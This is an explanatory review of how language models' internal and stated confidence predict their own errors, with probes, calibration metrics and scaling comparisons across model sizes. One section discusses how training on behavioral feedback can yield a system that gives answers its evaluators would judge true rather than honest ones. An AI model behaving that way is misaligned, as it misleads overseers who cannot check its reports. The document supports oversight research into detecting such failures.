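# Internal and stated self-knowledge in language models of different sizes

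## What it means for a model to know what it knows

A large language model, which produces text by predicting it one piece at a time, will nearly always answer a factual question, and its wrong answers tend to read much like its right ones. Researchers say a model has self-knowledge to the extent that something inside it, or something it writes, distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. This definition does not require consciousness or understanding. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) ask only whether a model's confidence ratings predict which of its answers are correct, and leave open what kind of process produces them.

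Much of the research starts from Kadavath and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that models can estimate whether their own answers are likely to be correct. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that these estimates improve with scale. Researchers have since looked for self-knowledge both in the numbers inside a model and in what the model writes when asked how sure it is. The two measures can disagree, and they may not improve at the same rate as models grow.

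### Layers, hidden states and model sizes

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of processing steps called layers. Each layer revises a token's vector using the text before it. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model converts the vector for the latest token into a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

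A hidden state is the vector that a model produces at one layer for one token. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state. The model therefore computes about 100,000 of these numbers for every token it reads or writes.

The "7B" stands for seven billion parameters, the numbers that are set during training. Parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. A model family is a group of models of different sizes that one developer built with a similar recipe. Qwen2.5 is convenient because it comes in seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B. Comparing models within a family keeps most other differences small, but not all of them. The 3B model tested in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) has 36 layers and the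 7B model has only 28, so it makes sense to give a layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth.

Training also comes in stages. A base model has only learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on example instructions and responses, often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that human raters prefer. A base model may not give usable answers about its own confidence. When Ghosh and colleagues offered a base model five confidence labels, from "certain" to "no idea", it used essentially two of them. But base models assign reasonably well-calibrated probabilities in multiple-choice tests, and instruction tuning and RLHF tend to damage that calibration even as accuracy rises, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*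 (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026). A comparison of small base models with large instruction-tuned ones therefore could not separate the effect of size from the effect of tuning.

### Four places to read self-knowledge

The most direct place to look is the hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property, here whether the model's answer is correct. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record its hidden states, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the classifier to those labels. The model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the results, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

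$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A linear probe for Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 weights $w$ and one constant $b$. A question-only probe reads the hidden state after the question, before the model starts answering. An answer probe reads hidden states while or after the model writes its answer.

Output probabilities are the second source. If $q_t$ is the probability that the model gave to token number $t$, in light of the question and the tokens before it, then the probability of a whole answer of $T$ tokens is the product:

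$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.72. Longer answers score lower because their probability is the product of more numbers below 1, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which gives 0.85 here. Even then, the number describes only one wording, and a model that is confident of a fact may still spread its probability over several wordings.

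Repeated sampling avoids the wording problem. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the software picks tokens, and checks whether the answers agree in meaning. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers per question. Semantic entropy, the usual measure, is low when the samples share one meaning and high when their meanings vary. The drawback is that ten samples take roughly ten times the computation of one.

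Finally, one can ask the model how sure it is. Its stated confidence is the number or phrase it gives in reply. Models also signal doubt less formally, by hedging or declining to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users and downstream software generally see only this written output. Only the developer and people who can run the model themselves can access its hidden states. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had to switch from GPT-4o to Gemma 3 27B, whose internals they could access, to alter a model's internal confidence.

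These sources overlap a little, but they are not interchangeable. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, describes a score based on the probabilities a model assigns to the digits it would use to state its confidence. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no correlation between stated confidence and either their probes or agreement among samples (0.086 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). The probes and the agreement among samples correlated moderately with each other in most of their tests.

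### Why size matters for oversight

The central question is whether self-knowledge read from a model's hidden states improves faster with model size than the model's stated self-knowledge. This matters because people can check a weak model's answers, but checking gets harder as models improve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that this difficulty makes honest communication of uncertainty a safety requirement.

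Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a drone that streams all its camera and laser-scanner readings to a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the scanner's points, so the drone may have much better estimates of its surroundings. Its developers cannot reward it directly for honest reports about things they cannot check. The paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge to be true.

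The theorem does not establish how likely that outcome is. It also does not cover methods that examine the model's internals, which is part of the appeal of probes. But probes have a related weakness because they are trained on answers that people have labeled right or wrong. Using a probe on questions nobody can check therefore means assuming that it still works on them.

If internal self-knowledge improves faster with size than stated confidence does, larger models will contain more signals of likely error that users never see, and overseers will have a strong reason to demand access to hidden states. Asking the model may be enough if stated confidence keeps up, at least where the model has no incentive to mislead. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026) reports that larger models generally assess themselves better, but that this finding rests on a limited set of results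 from models below 9B parameters or proprietary models of undisclosed size.

### Discrimination: AUROC

Any of these signals can be turned into a score for each answer. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the standard measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Its meaning is simpler than its name. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

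$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and its two wrong answers have scores of 0.6 and 0.3. That makes six pairs:

| | Wrong answer, 0.6 | Wrong answer, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 0.9 | right scores higher | right scores higher |
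| Right answer, 0.7 | right scores higher | right scores higher |
| Right answer, 0.4 | wrong scores higher | right scores higher |

The right answer scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Wu and Wei use probe error, which is 1 minus the AUROC, or 0.17 here.

A model with an AUROC of 0.83 can still have to withhold many correct answers to avoid most of its errors. Yona and colleagues find that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulate a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and reduce that to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers. This also withholds 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The loss becomes small only at around 0.95.

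AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score does not change it. That makes it useful for comparing signals on different scales. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values.

### Calibration: ECE and the Brier score

Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A model is calibrated if it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

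$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The choice of bins can change the ECE a lot. If all five answers in the example go into one bin, average confidence is 0.58, accuracy is 0.60 and the ECE is 0.02. If each answer gets its own bin, the ECE is 0.38. Real studies use far more answers, which reduces the effect, but the ECE of Ghosh and colleagues' probe signal still fell from 0.050 to 0.034 when they used 10 bins instead of 15.

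The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The five answers score 0.182, and a model that put 0.5 on everything would score 0.25.

Two hypothetical models state 90% confidence on every question. The smaller one is right 60% of the time and the larger one 90% of the time.

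| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | always 90% | always 90% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By ECE, the larger model is perfectly calibrated and the smaller one is badly overconfident. But each model states the same confidence for every answer, so its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong, and both models have an AUROC of 0.5. The only difference is that the larger model has learned more facts, which happened to raise its accuracy to the confidence it would have stated anyway. Calibration can therefore improve with size without any improvement in self-knowledge.

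The Brier score improves too, which may be surprising, since statisticians often recommend it as the more trustworthy measure. The score equals the squared calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term for how mixed the outcomes are. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence. The sum is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 for the smaller model and 0 − 0 + 0.09 for the larger one, so the improvement comes entirely from the first and third terms, while resolution stays at zero.

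Real models can come close to giving the same confidence for every answer. When Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. They also compared stated confidence with agreement among samples on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. After adjustment to a probability scale, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, better than the 0.070 for agreement. It had the lower error because it stayed near the overall success rate, but it had only half the resolution, so ranking the two signals by ECE would favor the less informative one.

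The reverse can also happen. Servajean and Servajean imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This person's AUROC is a perfect 1, but a user who trusted the 99% would be badly misled.

AUROC can be misleading when comparing models that differ in ability. A model that is better at a task has more information with which to judge its answers, so its AUROC can rise even if it makes no better use of that information. Servajean and Servajean tested three models on three tasks and found a correlation of 0.9 between AUROC and skill at the task. They recommend meta-d′, a measure from psychology that corrects for skill, but it was designed for tasks with two possible answers and fits open-ended questions less well. Comparing a probe with stated confidence on the same answers from the same model avoids much of this problem, because the model's skill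 is the same for both.

### Information in the model and information the model uses

A probe with a high AUROC shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a hidden state can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step reads.

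To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and measure the effect on the model's output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

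Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar test on a probe that predicts from Gemma-2-9B's hidden state whether a statement is true. They split the hidden state into thousands of separate features and compared those the probe weighted most with those the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to. The two sets overlapped by about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

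There is also good evidence that models use some internal confidence signal. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and added a vector to its hidden states to push them toward the pattern of high or low confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest toward low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed hardest toward high confidence. But the confidence it acted on was a poor guide to whether it was right, since hidden states at the same point in the text separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

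Information that a model doesn't use can still help an overseer, because a monitor can use it to flag doubtful answers. Stated confidence, however, can reflect only the information that the model's later processing uses, so a probe may become more accurate as models get larger without any change in the confidence they state.

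## Predicting from the question alone whether the model will be right

A model processes the whole question before it generates the first token of its answer. If its hidden states at that point indicate that the answer will probably be wrong, a system can look up the fact, switch to a stronger model or refer the question to a person without first generating an answer. A prediction made this early also can't depend on the answer's wording.

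### P(IK): training a model to predict its own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained four Anthropic models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. P(True), another measure in the paper, is instead the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being correct.

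Each model first answered every training question 30 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". A prediction of $p$ for that question then had a total loss of

$$L(p) = -20\ln p - 10\ln(1-p),$$

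which is smallest at $p = 20/30$. Training therefore pushed the prediction toward the share of attempts the model got right, which is more informative than a yes or no.

The prediction came from a "value head", an extra output that converts the hidden state at the question's last token into a probability. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage. They hoped this version would adapt to new tasks after seeing a few examples, but early experiments showed no major gain.

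They fine-tuned the entire model along with the value head, so P(IK) is not a probe in the usual sense, because training could change the hidden states rather than only fit a classifier to them. A good result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not how much of the information was there before training. Fine-tuning also makes any trend with size harder to interpret, because a larger model is a more powerful classifier and also knows more. The effect of fine-tuning may be modest, though. In *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning a 4B model to predict its own correctness raised the AUROC of a question-only probe by at most 0.04.

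On trivia questions held back from training, the 52B model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 and was very well calibrated. The smallest models had larger calibration errors. Kadavath and colleagues then tested the trivia-trained models on three tasks they had not seen in P(IK) training: arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. AUROC generally rose with model size on all three, and calibration tended to improve too. They tested only the 52B model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, because the problems were too hard for the smaller ones.

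The table shows the 52B model's results when P(IK) training used trivia alone and when it also used arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. GSM8K was new to the model in both cases. A question counts as known if the model got more than half its attempts right.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
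| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

A model can discriminate well on a new task even when its calibration is poor. The trivia-trained model ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.194. Including arithmetic in the training lowered the score to 0.042. The most common error on new tasks was underconfidence. This was worst on LAMBADA, where P(IK) was low for nearly every passage and the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%. A rule to withhold answers with a P(IK) below 50% would have worked reasonably well on trivia but would have withheld many correct LAMBADA answers.

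More varied training helped with ranking on GSM8K, but it did not fix calibration there. The model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

P(IK) responds sensibly to some changes in the prompt. The 52B model estimated an 18% chance of correctly identifying the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, even though training had used only questions without added context.

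### The difference between two averages

Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a much simpler method that leaves the model unchanged. They gave a model a trivia question and saved the hidden state $h$ at the last token, before the model generated anything. They then let the model answer and recorded whether it was right. After doing this for many questions, they averaged the hidden states that came before right answers (the set $R$), averaged those that came before wrong answers (the set $W$), and subtracted one average from the other:

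$$d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} h_i$$

The result $d$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, pointing from "wrong" toward "right". To score a new question $q$, one projects its hidden state onto that direction:

$$s(q) = h_q \cdot d$$

Suppose hidden states contained only two numbers and averaged (2, 1) before right answers and (1, 3) before wrong ones. Then $d$ is (1, −2). A new question with the hidden state (3, 1) scores 3 − 2 = 1, and one with (1, 2) scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the model is more likely to get the first question right than the second.

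This is still a linear probe, but its weights come from two averages and require no fitting. With 10,000 saved hidden states, the calculation takes less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. However, the method ignores how much each number in the hidden state varies from question to question, whereas a classifier fitted to the labels can learn to give a noisy number less weight. The raw score can rank questions, but it must be converted to a probability before its calibration can be measured.

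Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7B to 70B parameters. They used TriviaQA to compute the direction and choose the layer, then applied the same direction to five other sets of questions. These covered the birth years of notable people, which country a city is in, Olympic gold medalists, simple arithmetic such as 531 times 955, and GSM8K problems.

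They compared the direction with two alternatives. The first was the model's stated confidence, which they got by asking how sure it was that it could answer the question correctly and telling it to reply with only a percentage. The second was a predictor trained on the same trivia results. Its only input was the question's text, represented in a way that does not depend on the model being tested. All the numbers below are AUROCs.

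| Model | Score | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | direction | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| | stated | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| | question text | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | direction | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| | stated | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
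| | question text | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | direction | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| | stated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| | question text | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | direction | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| | stated | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| | question text | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
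| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | direction | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| | stated | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| | question text | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | direction | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| | stated | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| | question text | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The direction beat stated confidence in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions were on arithmetic and GSM8K, where the 70B model's stated confidence was better. Several of the smaller models' scores for stated confidence are almost exactly 0.5, the score a model gets by giving the same percentage for every question.

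The comparison with question text is less one-sided. On trivia, where both methods had training data, the text predictor did better than the direction for five of the six models, and a more flexible version based on decision trees did better for all six. With enough past results, then, one can predict errors on familiar kinds of questions without hidden states. The direction was more useful on subjects outside trivia, where it did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, excluding GSM8K. This makes sense for the city questions, which differ only in the city's name, so knowing which trivia topics are hard helps little.

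Even if the direction predicts correctness better than the question text does, it may not measure something specific to the model. The model's hidden state could reflect how famous a city is, which would help predict any model's errors. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this, since it reports that models shown only the questions predict their own correctness little better than other models do.

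### Where the signal appears and what it captures

The direction's predictive power levels off in the middle layers. For three of the four smallest models, the best layer for trivia was about halfway through. For Llama 3.3 70B it was layer 76 of 80, but the best layer for one subject can be a poor choice for another. At layer 32, the trivia direction would have reached an AUROC of 0.98 on arithmetic instead of 0.84, and would have outperformed the model's stated confidence. The 0.98 is probably somewhat too high because it comes from picking the layer after seeing the test results.

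Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt told them to answer in a fixed format. The questions that led to these replies scored very low, below most questions the models attempted and got wrong. Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction also captures confidence. The inference is reasonable, but they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when computing the direction, so the average for wrong answers included these cases. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from predicting that the model will decline to answer.

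Mistral 7B's individual birth-year predictions also fit the confidence interpretation. The correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Wrong answers with high scores were often near misses, such as 1892 instead of 1882 for A. A. Milne.

### Does the signal get stronger with size?

Cencerrado and colleagues find the strongest signal in Llama 3.3 70B, their largest model. It had the highest AUROC on trivia and medals, and its directions transferred well between more pairs of subjects than those of any other model.

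This is weak evidence for a trend. The only 70B model, a Llama, came fifth out of six on both birth years and arithmetic. Its AUROC averaged 0.80 over birth years, cities, arithmetic and medals, the same as the 32B model's. On trivia, it beat Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.02, despite being about nine times larger. Mistral 7B beat Ministral 8B by 0.06, though they are nearly the same size and come from the same developer, so something other than size had a larger effect there.

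In the Llama comparison, stated confidence improved more than the direction did. Between the 8B and 70B models, the average AUROC on the same four subjects rose from 0.53 to 0.72 for stated confidence and from 0.75 to 0.80 for the direction. This is only weak evidence against the idea that internal self-knowledge improves faster with size, because the models differ in other ways. The 70B model is instruction-tuned and from a later release, while the 8B model appears to be a base model, which would explain why its stated confidence was nearly useless.

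Other question-only results don't point in one direction either. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, found that probes separating known from unknown facts became less accurate from 8B to 31B. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked at many more models, 60 in all, but their probes predicted a problem's difficulty and not the model's own success. They fitted the curve

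$$1 - \rho = C N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty rankings, $N$ is the number of parameters and $C$ is a constant. For competition mathematics, with difficulty based on how human students did, $\alpha$ was 0.045, so a tenfold increase in size closes about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation. For GSM8K, with difficulty based on how a range of language models did, $\alpha$ was 0.020 and the same increase closes less than 5%. The best correlations were 0.88 and 0.58.

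Larger models thus seem to get better at representing what people find hard, which could improve a question-only probe even if the model learns nothing about its own weaknesses. But the GSM8K labels reflect other models' results, so the weak trend on GSM8K does not directly measure self-knowledge.

### The failure on mathematics

On GSM8K, the trivia direction had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.60, and the 70B model had the lowest. Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that this may be because recalling a fact and working out a sum depend on different internal processes. But the same direction did well on simple arithmetic, so the presence of numbers doesn't explain the low scores. GSM8K problems take several steps, and the prompt led models to give the final number without writing out any working. No model got more than 44.3% of the problems right.

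The hidden states did contain some information about whether the model would answer GSM8K questions correctly. When Cencerrado and colleagues computed the direction from GSM8K questions instead of trivia, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 50% to between 65% and 67%. So part of the failure came from using a direction computed from trivia.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) followed this up by fitting linear classifiers directly to results on mathematics and programming. Computing the two averages for the earlier direction also requires knowing which answers were right, so it is a little unfair of them to call it unsupervised. The more important change was training on the right kind of problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average AUROC over three mathematics benchmarks was 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a predictor using only the question's length and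 0.68 for one using its words. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports similar results for code, with an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a program will pass its tests, against 0.66 from prompt length.

Long reasoning makes the prediction harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. They sampled five answers to each problem and took the most common one.

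| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The model became more accurate as the linear probe became less accurate. A small neural network probe recovered most of the lost accuracy at high effort, which suggests that some of the information was still there in a form a linear probe can't detect. But the same kind of network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting the share of attempts that would succeed. More of the outcome may also depend on what happens during a long chain of reasoning, after the point where the probe is applied. If so, question-only probes will be least useful for models whose ability depends heavily on long reasoning, even if those models' hidden states are still as informative about plain facts.

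Even without long reasoning, a probe can predict correctness much better after the answer than before it. With Qwen 3.5 4B, Alkiek and colleagues compared a question-only probe, an answer probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the answer, and a classifier that sees only the question's text, averaging over runs with and without reasoning. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the AUROCs were 0.63 for the question-only probe, 0.83 for the answer probe and 0.53 for the text classifier. On a set of general reasoning tasks, they were 0.81, 0.92 and 0.74. The question-only probe and the text classifier both scored much higher on the reasoning tasks because more of the difficulty there is visible in the question. Success on the medical questions depends more on whether the model knows a particular fact, and the answer probe was far better at predicting that than the question-only probe.

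## Detecting errors in an answer as it is written

A question-only probe gives each question one score, but a model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked Mistral-7B-Instruct 30 times which letter appears in none of the names of the 50 US states. It answered Q, the correct letter, 15 times and X, which appears in Texas, 15 times. The hidden state at the end of the question is the same on every attempt, so a question-only probe can at best predict a 50% chance of a correct answer. An answer probe reads hidden states that the model computes after writing Q or X, which can differ between attempts.

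An early classifier of this kind judged ready-made statements. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell ran true and false statements through two models with about 7 billion parameters each, then trained a small neural network to tell the true statements from the false ones using the models' hidden states. As *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth so it could not rely on the vocabulary of one subject. The 2023 paper's title is a little misleading, because the models weren't lying or even answering questions. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts the classifier to multiple-choice tests by attaching each option to the question and choosing the option with the highest score.

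### Which token to read

Orgad and colleagues let models answer in any form, so a probe could read the hidden state at any of many tokens. Researchers usually choose the last token, because the model can use all the earlier text when it computes that hidden state. But in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", only "Hartford" answers the question, and the hidden states after it also have to support whatever the model writes next.

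They defined the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. For open-ended questions, they first searched the response for the known correct answer. If it wasn't there, they gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the question and response and asked it to copy out the short answer, allowing up to five tries and rejecting anything that did not appear word for word in the response. They then fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the last exact answer token, using separate validation data to choose the layer.

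The table shows AUROCs for two of the four models tested. The Winobias task is to identify whom a pronoun refers to, in sentences that sometimes go against gender stereotypes. The math questions are word problems.

| Model | Where the probe reads | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| | last token of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
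| | exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | end of question | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| | last token of response | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| | exact answer | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Probing later in the response does not always detect errors better. On trivia, the probe for Mistral did worse at the end of the response than before the model had written anything. The signal was generally fairly strong right after the question, weakened as the model began to write, peaked at the exact answer, then fell and partly recovered near the end.

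The gain over reading the last token also varies, from 0.02 for Llama on trivia to 0.18 for Mistral on math. On open-ended questions, the method of finding the answer may have helped the probe. A text search located the correct answers and a language model located the wrong ones, so the probe could have told correct answers from wrong ones by any consistent difference in where the two methods place the end of an answer. A deployed system wouldn't have the correct answer to search for, but the model could probably extract the answer from its own text. In a trial on 1,000 trivia responses, the four models did this successfully 95% to 99% of the time.

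Some methods for detecting hallucinations (fluent but false or fabricated statements) choose a token more simply. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reads the last token of the first sentence, because models often give their answer there. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) trains the detector to select the tokens.

### Transfer between skills, and errors that are hard to detect

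Orgad and colleagues also trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. They counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, to allow for signals that reverse on a new task. No score could fall below 0.5, so the fact that most were above it is little evidence that the probes work on new tasks. Someone using a probe on a new task wouldn't know whether a high output meant a correct answer or an error.

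On unfamiliar tasks, the probes rarely beat a more informative baseline, the model's output score for the least likely token in the exact answer. This score requires no hidden states and no training. The exceptions mostly involved tasks that need similar skills. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions and among three sets of common-sense questions. Probes trained on trivia also transferred to math, but transfer from math to trivia worked less well, and Orgad and colleagues have no explanation for this. They conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness instead of a universal one. If so, an overseer needs labeled examples of each kind of task a probe will monitor.

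Even within one task, some errors are harder to detect than others. When Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. They trained probes to distinguish such consistent errors from all other trivia responses, and the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. The AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which a model gave more than ten different answers. Repeated sampling also misses consistent errors. The probes for consistent errors did better on Winobias and math, with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.91.

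A probe can also choose between answers. Orgad and colleagues used one to pick the highest-scoring of 30 responses, which raised accuracy on trivia, Winobias and math. The gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer. So a model can have hidden states that favor the right answer and still usually write a wrong one. But these groups left much room for improvement, and the probe added very little on trivia questions that the model mostly got right.

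### Labeling long answers by web search

Unlike a trivia answer, a biography may contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, so a single score for the whole response isn't much use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score every token instead. They look for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity occupies a definite run of tokens. Other probes, such as those of Han and colleagues (2025), give each claim a single score. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) point out in *External Observers May See More Clearly* that such scores cannot be mapped onto individual tokens.

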